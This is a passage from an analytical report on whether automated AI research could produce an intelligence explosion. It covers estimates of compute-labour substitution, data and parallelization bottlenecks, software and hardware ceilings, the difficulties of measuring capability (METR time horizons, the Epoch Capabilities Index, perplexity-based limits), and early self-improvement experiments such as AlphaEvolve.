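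A limit of 30 would still allow a burst of rapid progress. Suppose the whole 30-fold gain arrived at once, with λ = 1, β = 0.72 and software quality now doubling every 4.5 months. The next doubling would take less than five days. Each later doubling would take about 65% longer than the one before, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while research effort could no longer grow. Seven doublings would take about seven and a half months, instead of more than two and a half years at today's pace, and by then progress would have slowed to roughly its present speed.

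### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They assembled 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year, with estimates of its staff, wages, computing power and the rental price of the chips it probably used. If companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs, then

ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/q),

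where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and q is the price of compute. The slope of the line that best fits the data is therefore an estimate of σ.

The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was 2.58. As compute became far cheaper relative to wages, companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, as you would expect if the two were good substitutes.

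Whitfill and Wu then tried a different assumption, that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. The number of these a company can afford is

x · K/T,

where T is the compute it uses for training and x is how much further good extrapolation makes the research budget go. If an experiment a thousandth of the full size gives a reliable answer, x is 1,000. Models had grown so quickly that a near-full-size experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each unit of compute became cheaper. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, as they would if thinking were a poor replacement for large experiments. On this assumption the estimate of σ was −0.10. Economic theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinkers achieve nothing without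 extra experiments.

The two values of σ imply very different things about an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, software progress accelerates whenever the returns to research effort, r, are above 1. If σ is below 1, it accelerates only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. A human team of constant size could then set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of the research budget counts, so Ho and Whitfill divided their estimates of r by three.

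Neither estimate of σ is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. A different constant fraction would give the same σ, but if the fraction varied over time, both estimates could be wrong. The one based on large experiments is especially vulnerable, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of such experiments never changed. The ratio also implies that research took a quarter of the combined total, whereas the later estimate for OpenAI leaves only a tenth for final training runs. The estimate based on raw compute is also doubtful because adding training compute to the regression changed σ completely, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

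The disagreement depends largely on whether small experiments predict what works in large models, which Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, calls a key crux. Chan and colleagues note that developers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that more research could improve these methods. More efficient algorithms alone don't solve the problem, because a method that halves the cost of an experiment also halves the cost of the largest training run, so the experiment still costs the same fraction of that run.

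Fixed hardware could also limit what good algorithms achieve once researchers have found them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which a model's capability is

C = min(A, T) · T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 achieves nothing until the company gets more chips. There is some evidence for a milder version. One study they cite found that algorithms for the main phase of training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they expected to have large computers, however. Researchers whose compute had stopped growing would look for methods that make better use of what they had.

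Companies are responding to the problem by buying more compute. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. But AI labour may still be growing faster than the hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. If that continues, the supply of automated researchers will grow faster than the compute available for their experiments, and the value of σ will matter more each year.

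### Data

Chan and colleagues cite a projection that internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Companies can pay experts to demonstrate difficult tasks, but experts may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for a system that already outperforms them. A shortage of good data could slow much of what people call algorithmic progress, most of which Epoch AI thinks might come from better data.

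The main way around a shortage of data is reinforcement learning from a model's own successful attempts at tasks with checkable results. Much of AI research is suitable, since an agent can alter a training program, run it and see whether the model learns faster. In biology, the check may be a slow, expensive experiment with an ambiguous result. Even where the method works, it partly replaces the shortage of data with a need for more compute to generate and test the attempts.

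Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish filtering the text used in early training from creating tasks for later training. Filtering probably gives a one-time gain, but AI could help design new tasks, so their supply might keep growing as AI improves.

### Tasks that AI can't yet do

Research that is nine-tenths automated can go at most ten times faster, if extra work on one task can't make up at all for too little work on another. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, allows for some substitution. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and AI labour is unlimited, research effort can rise to at most

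(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what people achieve alone. Here σ measures substitution between tasks instead of between labour and compute. If σ is 0 and α is 0.9, the limit is 10, as before. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, it is about 370. If AI can do only half the tasks, the limit falls to about 6.

Being able to do more tasks raises this limit but doesn't supply the labour needed to reach it. If AI learns new tasks while compute and efficiency stay fixed, the same machines have to spread their work more thinly. Progress on fixed hardware therefore accelerates only if two kinds of improvement are both fast enough. Suppose a 1% rise in software quality increases the work that each unit of compute can do by η% and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. Lasting acceleration requires

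λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1.

AI never does every task in this model. Progress can still accelerate without limit, because people's share of the work keeps shrinking.

To estimate how fast the share is shrinking, Tadepalli used data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, on the length of task that a model completes half the time. That length, measured by how long skilled people need, has doubled every four to seven months. The central estimate is 3.45 for the condition on tasks, well above 1, but only 1.07 for the condition on efficiency, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, which varied all the inputs within their uncertainty.

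Uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. Acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of simulations where efficiency improved most slowly, and in 85% of the fifth where it improved fastest. The model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute they would need for experiments and for training new models, so the 49% figure depends on the assumption that neither need holds them back.

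### Waiting for results

Epoch AI found that the length of training runs for leading models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also calculated that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, partly because a company that starts later with better chips and methods can still finish first. On current trends, leading systems would reach that limit around 2027. In an intelligence explosion, methods would improve much faster, so even a three-month run might be out of date before it ended.

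Developers can shorten the wait by making training more efficient or, as Chan and colleagues suggest, by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training. How far either approach can go is unclear.

Adding researchers doesn't necessarily speed up discovery, because some steps have to follow others. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but someone has to develop the simulator first.

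Trammell calls such tools *parallelization technology*. They include faster chips, which shorten each experiment, and software that helps many AI agents divide work without repeating one another's mistakes. If these tools improve at least as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual growth equation still holds. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve even more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

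No one could run every possible experiment at once. A model with ten trillion parameters, each either 0 or 1, has 2^(10 trillion) possible versions. Just storing them with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and read one another's records immediately. But copies also share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Cunningham and colleagues report a small test in which METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. The returns to spending on human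 contributors fell much more slowly. This was a single run on one problem, and better ways of organising the agents might change the result.

Physical experiments are harder to speed up. Chan and colleagues note that even AI systems that generally outperform people might not greatly accelerate technological progress as a whole, because it takes time to run experiments, set up supplies of specialised materials and comply with regulation.

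### Can progress keep accelerating without more inputs?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI can overcome these shortages well enough to produce a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress speeds up even if the number of researchers, the training compute and every other outside input stay the same. This is weaker than an explosion, since the acceleration could be slight or stop after a while. It also doesn't require AI to do all the research.

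They treat the loop as a chain with three links and multiply their strengths. Progress accelerates if

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per gain in AI capability) × (gain in AI capability per gain in software) > 1.

Each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The first link is the same ratio as r, but its inputs include compute as well as labour. They set it to 1 because algorithms and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the third link they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Tripling effective compute adds about seven points, so the loop keeps going only if seven points are enough to triple research effort, or about 15% per point, compounded continuously.

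The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that its models made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even that is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate such gains and research needs more than labour.

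But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the first eight points had raised productivity by only 20% in total, each of the last eight would have to have raised it by about 15%, which is right at the threshold. The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and research inputs have still only tripled, the return to research is about 2.1, and the threshold falls to about 7%. The fourfold gain would then be more than enough. Tadepalli's simulations depended heavily on the same uncertain number, so better measurements of efficiency progress would help more than another model of the loop.

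### Software and hardware together

The case for acceleration is stronger if AI improves hardware as well as software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research fields in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive, so a field that would slow down on its own can keep accelerating.

A simplified example with two fields, software and hardware, shows why. Suppose a 1% improvement in either field raises the speed of progress in that field by 0.7% and in the other by 0.4%. If only one field improved, its percentage growth rate would fall, because a 1% improvement would raise its speed by only 0.7%. If both improve by 1%, the speed of each rises by 1.1%, so their percentage growth rates rise.

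Discovery also needs money. If AI increases output, its owners can invest the extra income in more chips and research. In one simulation, software research is fully automated and AI does 5% of the work in the other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. If AI did the same share of tasks in every sector, 13% would be enough for explosive growth, according to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. At 8%, the long-run growth rate would double.

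These shares are low because the calculation lets AI labour make up for human labour indefinitely. If AI did 13% of the tasks, a thousandfold increase in AI labour would raise output about 2.5-fold, and a further thousandfold increase would do the same again. If the remaining tasks were bottlenecks, the gains would eventually stop. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, but they show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough, even if some work stays human at every stage, as in Tadepalli's model. Davidson and colleagues also warn that when the loops are only just strong enough, output could take many decades to become infinite.

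Before this research was complete, Forethought had published rough odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself. It gave about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, so the faster loops got lower odds. The hardware loops also depend on permission to build. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

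### When a discovery outside AI comes back

A discovery in another field speeds up AI research only if a chain of effects connects the two. The strengths of the links multiply, so one weak link weakens the whole chain. A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, for example, can save researchers from looking for approximations that are out of reach, but it doesn't make any model cheaper to train.

A better chip layout does feed back into research, but less than the size of the improvement suggests. Suppose a new layout cuts a chip's energy use by 10%. If energy makes up a fifth of the cost of computing, compute becomes 2% cheaper. A company that spends half its research budget on compute can then afford only about 1% more research, and only after a factory has made the chips. A new material requires more steps, because someone also has to produce it in quantity and show that it survives the manufacturing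 process.

Algorithms avoid most of this delay. Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%. If software improves threefold a year, that is about three days of normal progress, so a single discovery of this size makes almost no difference to the loop.

A model that learns to prove difficult theorems may also get better at analysing algorithms, so the ability behind a discovery can feed back even if the discovery itself can't. Cunningham and colleagues consider a *narrow* acceleration, an example of Chalmers's correlation obstacles, in which AI improves rapidly at mathematics, programming and other tasks with checkable answers but slowly at messier work. The feedback loop could then run at full speed without much effect on the wider economy, at least for a while.

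Discoveries can also help improve AI by making money. A cancer drug has nothing to do with computing, but a company that discovered one with AI could spend the profits on chips. Cunningham and colleagues say this kind of feedback already happens at AI companies, whose better models bring in more revenue. But these companies currently get most of their funds from investors, so a discovery that impresses investors could pay for more compute before it earns anything.

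### How high the ceiling is

Software can improve only so far, even with plenty of compute, data and time. Nobody can improve on the minimum spanning tree algorithm of November 2026 by more than a constant factor, because any algorithm for this problem has to look at every link in the network. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n² steps because the answer has n² entries, so further discoveries can lower the exponent of 2.25 by at most 0.25.

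Some limits are much closer than others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the small programs that carry out a chip's basic operations. If kernels already achieve 50% of the possible efficiency, even a very intelligent AI can at most double it. Progress can also stall if AI improves only part of a process. If a training run spends half its compute on each of two steps and AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one, the total falls by about half, and improving that step further barely reduces it. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the parts that AI can't improve use most of the resources.

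The physical limits on hardware are further away. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each arithmetic operation, more than 200 million times as much. Even if every operation had to erase ten thousand bits, chips could still become over 20,000 times more efficient. Spreading a calculation over more machines also eventually stops making it faster, because even at the speed of light, a signal needs a microsecond to cross a data centre 300 metres wide.

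A ceiling limits how much software can improve in total, but it doesn't determine how quickly software reaches that limit. The table compares steady doublings every 4.5 months with accelerating ones, where each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, as in the 17-month example.

| Largest possible software improvement | Time at a steady pace | Time with acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 32-fold (5 doublings) | 22.5 months | 14 months |
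| About 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 45 months | 17.5 months |
| About a million-fold (20 doublings) | 90 months | 18.7 months |

The accelerated times are somewhat too short, because improvement would slow near the ceiling. With a 32-fold limit, the loop would end before saving a year. With a 1,000-fold limit, almost four years of progress would fit into about a year and a half, and the last doubling would take less than two weeks. A sceptic who relies on ceilings therefore has to argue that the ceiling is close to the present level of software, and nobody yet knows how to measure that distance for AI software as a whole.

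## Measuring ability above the human level

Whether the feedback loop speeds up depends on how fast A, the quality of AI software, grows, so checking this requires measuring A. If A means efficiency, it has a natural unit, such as the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard. Capability is much harder to measure, especially once a system can do things that people can't. Researchers rely mainly on tests, which work best when the people who write and mark them know more than the system taking them.

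### Tests that fill up

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. One of the best known is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Random guessing scores 25%. GPT-3, the best language model when the exam came out in 2020, scored 43.9%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and in 2025 GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly. A model far more capable than GPT-4.1 could beat it by only about three points, and AI companies have stopped reporting the scores.

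Researchers can write harder tests, but someone has to know the right answers or at least recognise them. Human scores also become scarce, because an expert may need weeks for a task hard enough to challenge the latest systems. If no expert can do the task, as with the 500-move chess wins, there is no human score.

An ability that nobody has thought of won't be on any test. If grandmasters had written a chess strategy exam in 2016, they would have asked about the ideas they knew, and AlphaZero might have lost marks for its unfamiliar ones. Those ideas came to light because chess has a clear measure of success, which is winning games. In a field without one, the first sign of a new ability may be a surprising result.

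### How METR estimates a time horizon

The *time horizon* avoids some of these problems by measuring difficulty in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the length of the task. The curve has the form

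P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^α),

where t is the human time, h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and α says how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and α is 1, the agent succeeds on half of two-hour tasks, 20% of eight-hour tasks and 80% of half-hour tasks. Its 50% time horizon is two hours and its 80% time horizon is half an hour.

The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take a person, not by how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person. An agent also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Short tasks also don't add up to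 a long one. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

The result also depends heavily on the kind of task. In a list of the method's limitations, METR (2026) reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

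### Where long horizons break down

The curve is reliable only where there are tasks on both sides of the 50% point. Once an agent succeeds at nearly every task in the test, a few of the longest tasks determine where the curve crosses 50%. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than twenty. For its successor, Opus 4.6, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a METR estimate of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

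The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks, because METR has often had to estimate them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the horizons to allow for this uncertainty. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts raises them by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

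This is reassuring about the trend, since an error that makes every horizon twice as long leaves the doubling time the same. But an error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. If the people who did the hardest tasks were also the most skilled, those tasks would look too short and the trend too slow. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this with the public data. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised a similar concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no measured human times.

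More money would help only up to a point. Having three people attempt each of 100 month-long tasks would take METR 25 person-years of skilled work. Organising this might take a year, and if horizons double every four months, they would grow eightfold in that time.

For projects lasting years, even the definition of a time horizon becomes unclear. People usually do such work together, with advice from managers and colleagues, while METR's tasks are self-contained and involve no interaction with people. A three-year horizon could mean that an agent can do a three-year project alone, or that it can do so with the guidance an employee would get. METR says its existing tasks don't show which meaning is right. High reliability is also hard to measure, because a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no mistakes in the tasks themselves.

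The entrepreneur and author Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the test results also exaggerate what AI can do at work. He compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the horizons he infers from models' benchmark scores are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. A constant gap of this size could mean that real research is messier than a test, and it would not affect the growth rate. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. Slower growth matters more for the loop, although four months is a short period and his comparison uses inferred horizons.

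### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a broader set of tests of public models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. They added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and open-ended tasks that require judgment. METR's earlier chart had shown time horizons doubling about every four months, and some abilities have continued to improve exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

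The models did much worse on the tasks that call for judgment. In one, they had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

These results support the view that progress is fastest where a computer can check the answer. They are also relevant to AI R&D, which involves designing tests and choosing research directions as well as writing code. But METR tested only public models, and the leading companies have stronger ones. Human judges can also recognise a poor design more easily than a good one they don't yet understand, so their marking will become less reliable if models surpass them.

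### One score from many benchmarks

A *capabilities index* deals with full benchmarks by joining them together. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates how hard the questions are and how able the candidates are at the same time. For model m and benchmark b, the expected score is

σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

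C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar capability. If α is 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 27% is one unit below it, so they are three units apart. A computer then searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores. Two models can get comparable ratings even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link their tests.

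Anthropic's version of the ECI, the AECI, adds internal benchmarks to public ones. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, Anthropic introduced the AECI in its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview.

The scores have no natural zero. Epoch AI originally gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and now gives it 150, because it changed the scale. It therefore makes no sense to call a model with 165 points 10% better than one with 150. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval is about as wide as the gain from tripling a model's effective compute.

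A more serious problem is that the formula itself determines the size of a point. On any one benchmark, a rise from 50% to 73% counts the same as a rise from 88% to 95% because of the shape of σ. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that other curves would fit the data about as well and would space the models differently. The ranking of models would hardly change. Cunningham and colleagues asked how much productivity rises per ECI point, which doesn't require the scale to have a zero, but they still had to assume that a point means the same near the top of the scale as lower down.

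### The same progress on different scales

In chess, how fast a program appears to improve depends on the measure used. Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a rating on the usual Elo scale is the logarithm of the playing strength that sets the odds. If a program gains 50 Elo points a year on an opponent that never improves, and there are no draws, its rating rises linearly and its odds of winning grow exponentially, while its share of games won levels off as it approaches 100%.

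| Years | Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The share of games won almost stops rising while the other two measures keep climbing. All three columns correctly describe the same program, so whether someone calls its progress steady, explosive or nearly finished may depend only on which column they use.

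Time horizons and the ECI differ in much the same way. A chart of time horizons curves steeply upwards, while the ECI rises in closer to a straight line. Lewis argues that the two show essentially the same trend on different scales. When Epoch AI compared them, it took logarithms of the time horizons to make their growth roughly linear.

Lewis points out that, measured in minutes, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than all earlier progress in AI combined, because the time horizon rose from 293 minutes to 719. On a logarithmic scale, the step was about 1.3 doublings, compared with about 14 from a one-second horizon to Opus 4.5. The logarithmic scale seems closer to what most people mean by progress. But people's working times also rise steeply with difficulty, and a child may need hundreds of times longer than an adult to solve a multiplication problem. Lewis therefore suggests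 that time horizons may be growing exponentially because of how people's working times depend on difficulty, while AI ability grows at a steady pace.

This affects claims that progress has sped up. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster that October. The two findings appear to confirm each other, and both speedups roughly coincide with the arrival of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering.

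Lewis offers another explanation. Many new benchmarks since 2024 test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, and they separate similar models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. METR's longer tasks may do the same. If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 12% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it 36% of the time. Steady improvement can therefore look like a sudden acceleration when tests shift from single steps to long tasks. Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive, and the new models may really have been a larger advance than usual. Still, the agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems, because both may have changed in the same way at about the same time.

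### What survives a change of scale

Ord shows that whether growth is super-exponential often depends on the scale used to measure it. If a quantity grows as e^(t²), for example, its growth rate keeps rising, but its logarithm is t², which grows more slowly than any exponential. Singular growth is more robust to a change of scale, because if a quantity goes to infinity on a certain date, its logarithm does too.

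Even this fails if one of the measures has a ceiling. Suppose a system makes one mistake in every 100 tasks, then one in 1,000, and then none. The average number of tasks between mistakes goes to infinity, but the success rate only rises to 100%. A time horizon could become infinite in the same way. The agent would then complete every task of the tested kind, however long, but could still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person to learn something new. Ord also doubts that we could learn much about an explosion from such a measure, because it tracks the length of tasks and not the speed of the feedback loop.

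One kind of acceleration doesn't depend on the scale. If a company gets from one model to another in six months, and would have needed a year without AI's help, its progress was twice as fast on every scale that ranks the two models in the same order. The definition of an intelligence explosion refers to this kind of acceleration. But nobody observes the year without AI. A researcher can estimate it by extending an older trend, but deciding what that trend looks like again requires choosing a scale. The same caution applies to the 1.9-fold acceleration, derived from the AECI, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

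### Perplexity and the dispute over limits

In late 2026 the choice of yardstick became a question of policy. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that AI companies compare their models by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. For each token in a passage it has never seen, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The *loss* is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

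loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N, and perplexity = e^loss.

A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. The models' loss on this code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, the level at which they began to solve open problems in mathematics. If the loss is measured with natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

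Perplexity has the advantage of requiring no human baseline or judge, and it can keep falling after models have passed every exam. Unlike training compute, it also reflects improvements in algorithms. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who was unsure that perplexity was the right measure for limits on AI, but thought it much better than compute for this reason.

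Pachocki proposed that companies set common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a certain milestone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that as the basis for a limit it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

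His best evidence is a pair of OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on the AECI. The difference comes from later training, especially reinforcement learning. Developers measure perplexity after the first stage of training, so it doesn't reflect these gains. A limit on loss alone would also encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

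Companies also can't compare their losses directly, because each one measures loss on its own code. A company with repetitive code would get a lower loss than one with varied code, even if their models were equally good. A company that chose its own test could stay under a limit by picking text that is harder to predict. An independent evaluator with a secret test could prevent that, but would still miss whatever later training adds.

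In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, the ECI score at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the best score overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress, and it could slow progress less because companies would have more reason to improve the later stages of training. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

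Perplexity has its own problem of scale. A drop of 0.23 in loss took OpenAI from GPT-3.5 to models that solve open problems, but we can't tell from that number what another 0.23 would bring. Lewis compares perplexity to human reaction time, which has exact units and some connection with intelligence, although nobody thinks someone who reacts twice as fast is twice as intelligent.

### Measures that need no human score

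Open problems are a natural alternative, because a solution counts whether or not any person could have found it. OpenAI's October release, with progress on roughly one problem in eleven, is almost such a test. It would be better if a company published the list of problems beforehand and reported every attempt and its cost. But once a model has solved a problem, that problem can't be used to test later models, and the remaining problems are harder by an unknown amount. A problem's age is a poor guide to its difficulty. Erdős's conjecture had stood for 80 years, yet people improved on the model's result within weeks.

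Contests between systems have no fixed ceiling, because the opponents improve too. They can also reveal an ability that nobody has described, as AlphaZero's victories did. But their results apply only to the contest. Winning a programming competition 1,000 times out of 1,001 doesn't make a system 1,000 times better at programming. Even in chess, the best programs draw so often from the normal starting position that organisers have to start their games from unbalanced ones. A contest closer to AI research would give two systems the same hardware and budget, and compare the models they train.

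The resources needed to reach a fixed result give the clearest scale, because any reasonable view would agree on what half as much means. Epoch AI estimates how much less computing power developers need each year to reach the same capability score, which is the efficiency version of A. This kind of measure is little use for measuring new abilities, because there is no earlier figure to compare. Before 2026, for example, nobody could have bought a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture at any price.

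The most useful fixed result for measuring the feedback loop would be an improvement to AI. Researchers could give AI systems a fixed set of computers and record how long they take to cut the cost of training a standard model by 10%, then by another 10%, and so on. If each cut took less time than the last, the research would be accelerating on that hardware, regardless of how intelligence is measured.

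## Experiments with systems that improve themselves

Since 2025, researchers have built AI systems that improve other AI systems or themselves, and several of these experiments worked. But for an intelligence explosion, a system has to get better at finding the next improvement as well as at its task.

### The test for recursive gain

Suppose an AI agent scores 50 on some task. It rewrites its own code and scores 60, then rewrites it again and scores 70. These scores alone don't show a feedback loop, because the first version of the agent might have made the second round of changes just as well. Shrinking gains wouldn't rule out a feedback loop either. If the second round had added only 3 points, the agent might still have become better at making improvements but faced a harder problem.

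Researchers can test whether a new agent is better at making improvements by giving it and the old agent the same 60-point program and the same budget, then comparing how far each improves the program. If the new agent gets further, there is a *recursive gain*. The loop speeds up only if such gains outpace the growing difficulty of the problems.

There is good reason to expect some recursive gain, because rewriting an agent's code is programming, and an agent that becomes a better programmer can use that skill in the next round of rewriting. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes such improvements as "hopefully compounding".

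The effect of an improvement also depends on which part of the system changes. A new scaffold gives the same model better tools and instructions. A change to the *weights*, the adjustable numbers inside the model, alters the model itself. A new training method can benefit every later model, but it has no effect until someone uses it to train one.

### AlphaEvolve and the cost of training

Users must give AlphaEvolve a starting program and a function that scores each new version. Google's Gemini models take earlier versions and their scores as input and suggest edits. A computer runs and scores each edited program, and a database keeps a varied set of good ones as a basis for further edits. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *AlphaEvolve* that this method only works for problems that a machine can grade.

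AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method of this kind, from 1969. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20%.

Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve made one kernel used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut training time by 1%. The kernel must therefore have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time.

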